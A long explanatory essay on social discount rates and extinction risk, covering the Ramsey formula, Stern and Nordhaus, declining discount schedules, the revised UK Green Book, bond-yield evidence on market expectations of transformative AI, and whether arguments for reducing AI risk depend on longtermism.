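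People corrected the mistake of leaded petrol late, after it had done terrible harm, but the lead in children's blood still fell within twenty years of the first national limits. An extinction could not be corrected, so anyone who wants to prevent one has to act on a forecast that may be wrong, as Berg and his colleagues did. Their mistake delayed research by a few months, and a mistaken pause in AI could do a good deal more harm.

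## Should a society give less weight to later generations?

A government that spends money now to protect people a century from now has to decide how much weight to give those people's losses relative to the cost to its current citizens. The social discount rate it uses depends partly on how rich later people will be, which economists can try to forecast, and partly on whether wellbeing matters less because it comes later, which is an ethical question.

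### The Ramsey formula

The standard formula for the social discount rate is r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the annual growth rate of consumption per person, and η is roughly the percentage by which the benefit of an extra dollar falls when consumption per person rises by 1 percent.

The formula comes from comparing a dollar today with a dollar next year. Let c be consumption today, and suppose that one more dollar adds c^(−η) to wellbeing. Next year consumption will be c(1+g), so one more dollar will add only (1+g)^(−η) times as much. A society with pure time preference also divides next year's wellbeing by 1+ρ. Next year's dollar is worth 1/(1+r) of today's, so

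1 + r = (1+ρ)(1+g)^η

For rates of a few percent, the right-hand side is close to 1 + ρ + ηg. This means a society discounts future consumption because it comes later (ρ) and because the people who get it will be richer (ηg).

The discount rate can therefore be positive even if ρ is zero. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If η is 1, an extra dollar will do them a seventh as much good as it does us, and r is 2 percent. If η is 2, it will do them about a fiftieth as much good, and r is 4 percent.

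The term ηg applies to money, so it is a poor guide to how we should weigh an illness or a death. Britain's Treasury long accepted this point. Its guidance discounted most things at 3.5 percent but health at 1.5 percent, leaving out the 2 percentage points for rising wealth, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury.

### The case against pure time preference

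Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when a person lives cannot affect the value of her happiness. Ramsey agreed in 1928, calling pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on weak imagination. He may have been less sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he wrote that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the eventual cooling of the world had almost no present value.

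Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the fullest case against giving later generations less weight in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They asked the reader to imagine learning, at 21, that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. At a pure time discount rate (ρ) of 1 percent a year, Cleopatra could have given everyone alive today, combined, about as much weight as a dozen of her contemporaries. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar example in which, at 1 percent, the welfare of a million people 1,500 years from now counts for about a third as much as one person's today.

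Cowen and Parfit thought that we should account separately for uncertainty and rising wealth, the usual reasons for discounting. Neither is a reason to give less weight to a death that is certain to happen, but a yearly discount on wellbeing would give that death less weight the later it happened.

People can defend pure time preference without believing that later wellbeing is worth less in itself. Beard and Kaczmarek compare such people to a parent who cares most about her own child but does not think the child's happiness is worth more than a stranger's. The question is then whether a society has good reasons to be similarly partial towards people closer to it in time.

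### How much should the present save?

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999) that strict impartiality would require people alive now to save too much. Savings grow, so whatever one generation gives up can benefit all the later ones. In the simplest model, capital earns the same return however much of it there is, and a society with no pure time preference should always save a share 1/η of its income. That share is two-thirds if η is 1.5, but if η is 1 the society should save everything, so nobody would ever consume anything. If capital earns 5 percent and η is 1.5, a pure time preference (ρ) of 2 percent reduces the share from two-thirds to 40 percent.

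Ramsey had met the same problem. Under his rule, people should save until they reached "bliss", the point at which more consumption would make them no happier. He calculated that a family with 500 pounds a year should save about 300.

Arrow found equal treatment of the generations reasonable in itself, but he thought it wrong to require any one generation to save as much as equal treatment demands. He concluded that people may give their own generation extra weight.

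Much of this burden comes from the assumption that capital always earns the same return. In the standard growth model, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and capital earns about a third of national income. The best long-run saving rate is then at most about a third, even with ρ at zero. This is more than most rich countries save, but it would not leave people destitute.

Cowen and Parfit replied instead that if no generation is obliged to give up more than a certain amount, we can set that limit directly. A discount rate is a bad substitute, because it also reduces the weight of harms that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice.

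### Ranking futures that never end

Other economists found a mathematical obstacle to impartiality. If there is no last generation, an endless series of good lives and an endless series of slightly better ones both add up to infinity, so we cannot rank them by their totals. Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960 that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few plausible conditions must be impatient to some degree. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

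- A future is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.
- Swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes no difference.
- Tiny changes in the generations' wellbeing never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

A simpler argument shows how such a conflict can arise. In one possible future, only the first generation is happy. In others, the only happy generation is the second, the hundredth or the millionth. An impartial ranking has to count all these futures as equally good. But the later the happy generation comes, the longer the future matches one in which no generation is happy. If futures that match for long enough must be almost equally good, then one happy generation is no better than none, which breaks the condition that a gain for one generation is an improvement.

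This argument uses a condition against sudden jumps that is stronger than Diamond's and easy to reject. Someone who calls two futures almost equally good because they differ only in the remote future is already discounting.

Koopmans's proof also gives little support to the rates economists use, because it requires some impatience but a ρ of a millionth of a percent would be enough. If humanity has at least some fixed chance of dying out each year, expected total wellbeing is finite even without pure time preference, as long as wellbeing per generation has an upper limit. We could also accept that some pairs of futures can't be ranked, and call one future better than another when its running total of wellbeing moves ahead and stays ahead. This would still settle most choices a government faces.

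### Special ties and citizens' wishes

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss an argument by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who extends this idea to whole generations. The next generation consists of our children, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. The present generation as a whole may therefore have reason to care most about the next.

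Mogensen accepts that this does not fully justify pure time preference, because kinship depends on distance in the family tree rather than in time. A rule based on kinship would give people less weight with each generation, whether generations were 20 or 40 years apart.

Special ties also seem to matter less when we harm people than when we help them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit accepted that a government may generally put its own citizens first. But he thought it could not justify moving a nuclear test to a distant ocean by arguing that the fallout would kill foreigners instead. Developing a technology that poisons later generations is more like moving the test than like giving our children a benefit that we could have left to later generations.

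The remaining argument is the democratic one that if citizens prefer the present, perhaps their government should too. Economists often follow this approach. *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (Noy and Noy, 2022) describes how economists infer the social discount rate from returns on financial assets, and so take people's existing time preferences as given. The paper calls this "buck-passing", since the practice leaves the moral judgement to others.

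One problem is that market returns mostly reflect how people plan their own lives. A woman who borrows for a holiday shows that she wants it soon, but not that she thinks her great-grandchildren matter less. In Shane Frederick's survey, most people said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year. Even if citizens did prefer the present, the people who would suffer from their choice have no vote. *Forthcoming change*, a notice about British guidance on transport projects, describes pure time preference as society's impatience and accepts that this is hard to defend when a project affects people who are not yet alive. It tells analysts of very long projects to test a ρ of zero.

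Together, these arguments can justify a limit on sacrifice and perhaps some extra concern for the next generation or two. They do not support discounting everyone's wellbeing at a fixed yearly rate, because that keeps reducing the weight given to later generations long after anyone could notice a difference in kinship.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The choice of discount rate dominated a dispute over climate change between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for immediate, large cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, using his own model, recommended starting with modest cuts and increasing them over time. The table shows their main assumptions and what each implies for a harm of 1 trillion dollars in 100 years.

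| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249 billion dollars |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4.7 billion dollars |

Stern would pay up to 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same harm. Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent reflects only the chance that humanity dies out, so he has no pure time preference in the strict sense. The two would still disagree even if Nordhaus adopted the same ρ. With his other assumptions unchanged, Nordhaus's discount rate would be 4.1 percent, and he would value the harm at about 18 billion dollars. Pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their original discount rates, and the rest comes from η and expected growth.

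Nordhaus chose his parameters to match the returns that investors earn. He argued that if other investments return 5.5 percent, spending on emissions cuts that return less leaves later people poorer than they could be. This is a good argument if someone makes the other investment and leaves the proceeds to the people climate change harms. If we spend the money on ourselves, climate change still harms them and they get no compensation.

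Nordhaus also offered a thought experiment in which climate change costs the world 0.1 percent of its consumption every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up more than half of a year's world consumption today to prevent this. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the losses continue for so long. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, it can expect to last about another thousand years, and 0.1 percent of consumption for a thousand years adds up to a full year's consumption.

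The dispute over η is partly about inequality. In the passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Nordhaus described η as aversion to inequality between generations, and a high value means that we should sacrifice little for richer descendants. Stern and a co-author replied that the same number should then apply to rich and poor people today. If η is 3, a value in one of Nordhaus's examples, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's income as it does for the rich person. A government should then transfer money from the rich person to the poorer one even if 99 percent of it is lost on the way. Few economists who favor a high η for discounting recommend such transfers.

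Parfit objected that some future people will be poor even if the average person is rich, and that we should not discount their wellbeing just because they have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should be the first to help, since helping would be a smaller sacrifice for them than for us. This answer works for poverty, which later people can relieve, but not for a harm that nobody will be able to undo.

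Economists agree more about the discount rate than about the reasons for it. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended long-term rate was 2 percent and the mean about 2.3 percent. More than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable, and over 90 percent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 percent. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent. Nordhaus's 5.5 percent is well above the range most of them accepted, though he was estimating the return on risky capital and they were asked about a risk-free rate.

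### Why the rate should fall with distance

In 1998 Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for more distant outcomes. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, we should average the discount factors, not the rates, as with the group whose members discount at those two rates.

| Delay | Factor at 1 percent | Factor at 7 percent | Average factor | Implied yearly rate |
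|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5 percent |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7 percent |
| 300 years | 0.051 | 0.000000002 | 0.025 | 1.2 percent |

The implied rate moves towards 1 percent as the delay grows. A constant rate of 4 percent would give a harm in 300 years less than a three-thousandth of the weight that the average gives it.

Christian Gollier pointed out that a similar calculation gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to 2.70 dollars at 1 percent and to 868 dollars at 7 percent. The average is 435 dollars, which implies a rate of 6.3 percent, and this rate rises the longer the dollar is invested. The two calculations conflict because both leave out how much good a dollar would do in each case. Gollier and Weitzman later showed that when this good is included and the uncertainty is lasting, both calculations support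 a rate that falls over time.

The uncertainty must be lasting for the implied rate to fall as the delay grows. If the rate were set randomly at 1 or 7 percent each year, the high and low years would tend to cancel out, and the implied rate would stay at about 3.9 percent however long the delay. Freeman and Groom found that in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, good and bad years did not persist enough to make the rate fall much. It fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility that growth would settle at a lower level for a long time. They concluded that the risk-free rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

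If officials restart a schedule of falling discount rates each year without learning anything new about the right rate, they can make a government time-inconsistent, like a person who discounts hyperbolically.

### What governments use now

British government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury revised its approach to discounting on October 28, 2026. According to the University of York (2026), the headline discount rate fell from 3.5 to 3 percent, the first significant change to discounting in the manual for a quarter of a century. Ministers accepted in full 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations and accepted another five in part.

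The old discount rate of 3.5 percent consisted of 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growth (2 percent growth multiplied by an η of 1), and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5 percent, raised η to 1.25 and lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent. They then subtracted 0.5 for the chance of an economic disaster, since savings are worth most to people who have become poor, which gave 1.875 percent. After comparing this with government bond yields, a survey and the practice of other countries, they recommended rounding it to 2 percent. They also recommended adding 1 percent because most projects pay off least when the economy is weak.

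The table compares the schedule that HM Treasury used before the review with the one Freeman and Groom recommended. Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so an outcome 40 years away is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for the next ten.

| | Before the review | Recommended, most projects | Recommended, protection against disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–30 | 3.5 percent | 3 percent | 1.5 percent |
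| Years 31–75 | 3 percent | 2.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Years 76–125 | 2.5 percent | 2.25 percent | 0.75 percent |
| Weight after 100 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The last column is for projects such as preparing for pandemics, which do little good in most years and a great deal in the worst ones. A benefit from such a project a century from now would have more than four times the weight of one from an ordinary project. Freeman and Groom advised against using any standard rate beyond 125 years, because the effects of small errors in the rate grow too large. They also wanted to drop the extra test with ρ at zero. For projects that affect later generations, they wanted officials to report the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

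The United States has gone back to higher discount rates. In 2003 the White House instructed agencies, in guidance called Circular A-4, to use both 3 and 7 percent when analysing regulations. The 3 percent rate approximates the return on long-term government debt, and the 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent, and with lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 version, which allows an additional test at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

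An agency that uses both rates can get two opposite answers about a long-delayed harm, as in the case of the chemical plant.

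## How do extinction risk and expected growth change the discount rate?

Even someone who gives every generation equal weight has a reason to discount distant wellbeing, because humanity may die out before later generations exist. If she expects advanced AI to make later people very rich, she also has a reason to discount future money steeply. Both reasons depend on forecasts, so news about AI can change her discount rate even if her values stay the same.

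### Extinction risk as a discount rate

The extinction hazard, h, is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year if it has survived until then. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is (1−h)^t. Someone who has no pure time preference and wants the highest expected wellbeing will multiply each year's wellbeing by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it:

W = u₀ + (1−h)u₁ + (1−h)²u₂ + …

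Here u₁ is the wellbeing of everyone alive one year from now if humanity still exists. The weights are the same as in exponential discounting at a rate of h/(1−h), which is very close to h when h is small.

This kind of discounting depends on not knowing when humanity will go extinct. If everyone knew that humanity would end in exactly 100 years, they would give full weight to each year before then and none to the years after. Growiec and Prettner show that extinction then has no effect on the discount rate.

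Nicholas Stern's assumed extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year implies that humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. Stern conceded in his review that this risk seemed high, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng objected that it was too high. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000, yet our species is roughly 300,000 years old. This is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes are less dangerous than Stern's figure implies, although only survivors can observe such a record. It provides little evidence about dangers that people have created since 1945.

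Ng's objection makes little difference over a century. If h is 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the weight on an outcome 100 years away rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The weight on an outcome 5,000 years away rises much more, from less than 0.01 to 0.61. The expected length of humanity's future also grows, from about 1,000 years to about 10,000.

### The paradox of doom

A person's own risk of death is one reason for impatience, and Growiec and Prettner asked whether extinction risk works the same way. The answer depends on whether the person cares about her descendants. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and births exactly replace these deaths.

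| | Discount rate if h is 0.1 percent | Discount rate if h is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| She cares only about herself | 1.1 percent | 2.0 percent |
| She cares equally about everyone in her family line | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent |

If a saver cares only about herself, it makes no difference whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If she cares about her whole family line, births make up for individual deaths, because someone in the family will still be there to enjoy what she saves, but nothing makes up for extinction. A tenfold rise in the extinction hazard therefore raises her discount rate tenfold, while a selfish saver's rate does not quite double.

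If her family grows by 1 percent a year, the hazard h is 0.1 percent and she cares about the total wellbeing of the family's members, she will give later years more weight than earlier ones. Growiec and Prettner have to assume that the hazard outweighs population growth, because otherwise the expected total is infinite. If she cares about the family's average wellbeing instead, its growth doesn't change the weight she gives each year.

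Growiec and Prettner's paradox is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. If safety research takes 30 years to produce any benefit, that benefit keeps 97 percent of its weight when the annual extinction risk, h, is 0.1 percent, but only 74 percent when h is 1 percent. They suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They allow an exception when people believe that a measure will reduce the danger, because people can then lower their estimate of the risk as they approve the measure, which makes them more patient again.

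This exception is very large, because the purpose of safety spending is to reduce the danger. A woman who learns she has a 20 percent chance of dying this year may sensibly stop paying into her pension, but she will pay a lot for a drug that would cure her. Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates but do not model the choice of how much to spend on safety. Their argument is most convincing for ordinary long-term investments and for safety measures that are slow or that few people trust.

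*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews some evidence that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply after 1946, and girls' schooling increased by about 3 percent for each extra year of life expectancy. These people were all responding to risks to their own lives or their children's. Nobody has shown that people would respond the same way to a risk of extinction, which they may find harder to believe in.

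### Does a greater danger make safety more valuable?

Many people who worry about extinction reason that the greater the danger, the more valuable it is to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is

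0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v + … = 4v

If we remove all the risk from this century and leave later centuries as they are, the total rises to 5v. The gain is only v, one century's worth of human wellbeing.

Removing this century's extinction risk brings the same gain at any level of risk. If each century is worth v and carries a risk of R, the expected value of the future is v(1−R)/R. Removing this century's risk raises that to v/R, a gain of v. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

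So the paradox of doom holds for permanent reductions in risk, but not for a measure that removes the risk for one century, because the value of that measure stays the same as the risk grows. Permanently halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent per century adds 5v, whereas halving it from 2 to 1 percent adds 50v.

Thorstad's result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 percent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for this century and can expect 99v from later ones. The expected value of the future is therefore 0.8 × 100v, or 80v. Removing this century's risk raises it to 100v, a gain of 20v. The gain would be 40v if this century's risk were 40 percent.

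The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. This implies a discount rate that falls once the dangerous period ends. A risk of 20 percent a century corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.22 percent a year, and a risk of 1 percent a century to about 0.01 percent a year. How much this matters depends on how soon and how far the risk falls, as the table shows.

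| How long the risk stays at 20 percent a century | Gain from removing this century's risk if it then falls to 1 percent | Gain if it then falls to 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 20v | 2,000v |
| Five centuries | 8.8v | 820v |
| Twenty centuries | 1.3v | 30v |
| Forever | v | v |

Defenders of the hypothesis argue that the risk was low for nearly all of human history, so a period of high risk would be the exception. They also expect richer societies to spend more on staying alive. If people settled distant planets, no single disaster could easily reach them all. Advanced AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, if people can make it safe.

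Thorstad doubts that these arguments support such a large and rapid fall in risk. New technologies may keep bringing new dangers, so that the risk stays high or repeatedly rises and falls. One defence of the hypothesis is that if we woke up in the 41st century, we would not expect that century to be as dangerous as ours. But we would then know that humanity had survived, which is much more likely if the risk fell.

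Critics also question the assumption that every century is worth the same. If this century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, removing this century's 20 percent risk adds 5v. If the nth century is worth n²v, it adds 45v. Thorstad accepts such growth and thinks his conclusion survives it. But if every century from the eleventh onwards were worth a million times as much as this one, the gain would be about 107,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20 percent in every later century.

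The dispute also depends on how confident each side can be. Someone who gives the most hopeful case in the table only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 percent forever, should still put the expected gain at about 200v. Thorstad can keep the expected gain close to v only if the time of perils is very improbable. Neither side has evidence about the distant future that could justify such confidence. A critic could still refuse to let small chances of enormous gains dominate a decision.

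### Why expectations about AI could raise interest rates

Financial markets might provide some evidence of what people expect from AI. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect to die soon. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

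Adding the extinction hazard to the Ramsey formula gives roughly r = ρ + h + ηg. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, so the real interest rate is 2 percent with 1 percent growth and no extinction risk. They define a transformative boom as growth of at least 30 percent a year, which would raise the rate to about 31 percent. If growth stays at 1 percent but people see a 20 percent chance of extinction over the next ten years, the hazard is about 2.2 percent a year and the interest rate rises to a little over 4 percent.

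A high interest rate could therefore mean that investors expect an AI boom, an AI catastrophe or some chance of each, or that they have become more impatient. In policy decisions, a boom would reduce the weight given to an extra dollar for later people but not to their wellbeing, whereas extinction risk reduces both.

In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same economists pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. They also wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

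This conclusion is convincing if the question is whether investors think transformative AI is likely. At a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year real interest rate would be about 9 percent, whereas the US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. Smaller probabilities are much harder to detect. Suppose lenders see a 10 percent chance that growth of 30 percent a year will begin in ten years, and otherwise expect growth of 1 percent. On Chow and colleagues' assumptions, the 30-year rate would rise only from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years would have almost exactly the same effect, because after the boom people would be about 210 times as rich as they are now and a repaid dollar would be worth almost nothing to them.

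Investors also can't easily profit from correcting a mistake of this kind. An investor who expects extinction can gain only by borrowing money and spending it before extinction happens, and few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate.

### Does faster growth really raise interest rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link using growth forecasts from 89 countries, along with yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and keeps it until it is repaid. When forecasters raised their prediction of long-run growth by one percentage point, real interest rates tended to rise by about half a point. If this relationship held for a boom of 30 percent a year, the interest rate would be about 17 percent rather than 31. But the changes in expected growth in the data were tiny compared with such a boom, and they explained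 at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates.

Chow and colleagues also describe conditions under which a boom would not raise interest rates:

- AI might make the future more uncertain, so that people save in case things go badly. If η is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, this caution lowers the interest rate by 2 points.
- People might care mainly about how rich they are compared with others. If everyone became richer together, an extra dollar would be worth as much to them as before.
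- AI might create new goods that people want so much that money stays valuable even to the very rich.

The last two conditions would not stop fear of extinction from raising interest rates. Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as evidence because share prices are harder to interpret. A boom might raise companies' profits, but it would also make investors discount those profits more steeply. The most successful AI developer also might not be publicly traded.

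### How bond yields respond to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues describe, these releases should have raised long-term yields. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A 2025 version of the paper found the same pattern for releases in 2023 and 2024.

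The fall could be partly chance. Over the three weeks before and after a release, the probability of such a large movement was about 4 percent in one test and 8 percent in another, after allowing for the number of bonds examined. Over six weeks on each side, the probabilities were 13 and 15 percent. Many of these periods also overlap, because 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around the dates of 17 releases, forecasters moved their predicted arrival of general AI earlier, and yields fell clearly. Around the other 13, they moved it later, and the changes in yields were small enough to be chance. Oddly, these disappointing releases did not raise yields, possibly because they were not so disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence by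 2040, the probability rose slightly even around those 13 dates.

In a simple model like the one Chow and colleagues use, falling yields mean that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. If growth alone explained the average fall, each release would have to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If extreme outcomes alone explained it, each release would have to lower the yearly probability of extreme outcomes by about 0.1 points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors in 2022 would then have believed that probability was at least 2.9 percent a year, or 59 percent within 30 years. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible.

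They also found direct evidence that fear of extinction was not the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative prices. Around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields even if investors expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more.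 Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), had the opposite result. In that model, people compete to be wealthy when AI arrives because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and this competition raises interest rates beforehand.

Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so push interest rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, explains the same puzzle through the government's finances. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government can repay its debts more easily, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which did not change consistently around the releases.

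If good news about AI can lower yields, as in these explanations, then low interest rates are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI seems to affect the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it.

Long-term yields rose in 2026 for reasons that may have little to do with how much people expect to consume in the future. In May, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Analysts cited spending on AI infrastructure, fears of inflation and changing expectations about the central bank. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) describes yields also rising in August and emphasizes the government's growing debt. A Reuters columnist suggests that bond markets may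 finally be adjusting to the scale of AI spending.

These yields include expected inflation, and they were still far below the 31 percent that would accompany a boom in Chow and colleagues' calculation. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if the AI they run never transforms the economy.

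## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on caring about the distant future?

The philosophers who made preventing human extinction a leading moral cause were thinking mainly of people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. Their argument is much weaker for anyone who discounts the future at even a small constant rate, though such a person may still want to reduce the risk from AI because AI could kill them.

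### The argument from future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars. He assumed 10 billion people for each star in our local supercluster of galaxies and calculated that more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of that length.

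Greaves and MacAskill argued in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future, a century or more away, are the most important feature of what we do today. They expected at least a trillion trillion future lives, mostly because humanity might settle space or create conscious computers. They also considered a lower figure of 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years. Even then, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save a million lives on average.

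On the lower figure, spending to protect the far future does not always save more lives than spending on people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark is malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. Spending 100 dollars on health systems to prevent pandemics would save about 0.02 future lives on the lower figure and 200 million on the higher one.

All these sums give a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. The table shows how a constant discount rate changes the lower figure.

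| Yearly discount rate | Future lives after discounting | Lives saved by lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 percent | 10 billion | 100 |
| 3 percent | 3.3 billion | 33 |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, everyone who will ever be born counts for about as much as 10 billion people today, which is not many more than are now alive. Settling space hardly changes this, because it would take so long. If humanity filled the galaxy 10,000 years from now with 10 trillion trillion people per century, all of them together would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of one person today.

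Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future, and it could if the discount rate fell towards zero the further ahead one looked. Under hyperbolic discounting that starts at 1 percent a year, someone born in 10,000 years still gets about a hundredth of the weight of someone alive today.

Longtermists can reply that the ethical arguments for discounting wellbeing at a fixed rate are weak. But even without discounting, a later extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year would reduce the expected number of future lives from 100 trillion to 100 billion.

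### If the danger is close

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that people can worry about AI without accepting long-termism. If AI that does not do what people intend arrives within a few decades, it might kill the reader and everyone she knows. Alexander thought this was a better way to persuade people than asking them to care about the year 30,000.

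His argument depends on when the danger comes. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2059 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These forecasts are now old, and in 2024 Seth Herd wrote in a comment on his own essay that many people had since moved their forecasts much earlier.

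In that essay, *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, Herd claims that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. This seems too strong, since the median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' household survey still gave a life saved in 25 years about a sixth of the weight of one saved today. More usefully, Herd observes that people who tell him AI would not kill anyone often turn out to mean that it will not arrive in their lifetimes. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about when AI will arrive, and better evidence could settle it without changing anyone's values.

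Alexander accepted that concern for later generations can change a decision. Suppose that poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and that we could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. Someone who counts only living people would be indifferent, while someone who also counts later generations would choose to remove the risk of war. He thought real choices were rarely like this.

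### What a small reduction in risk is worth

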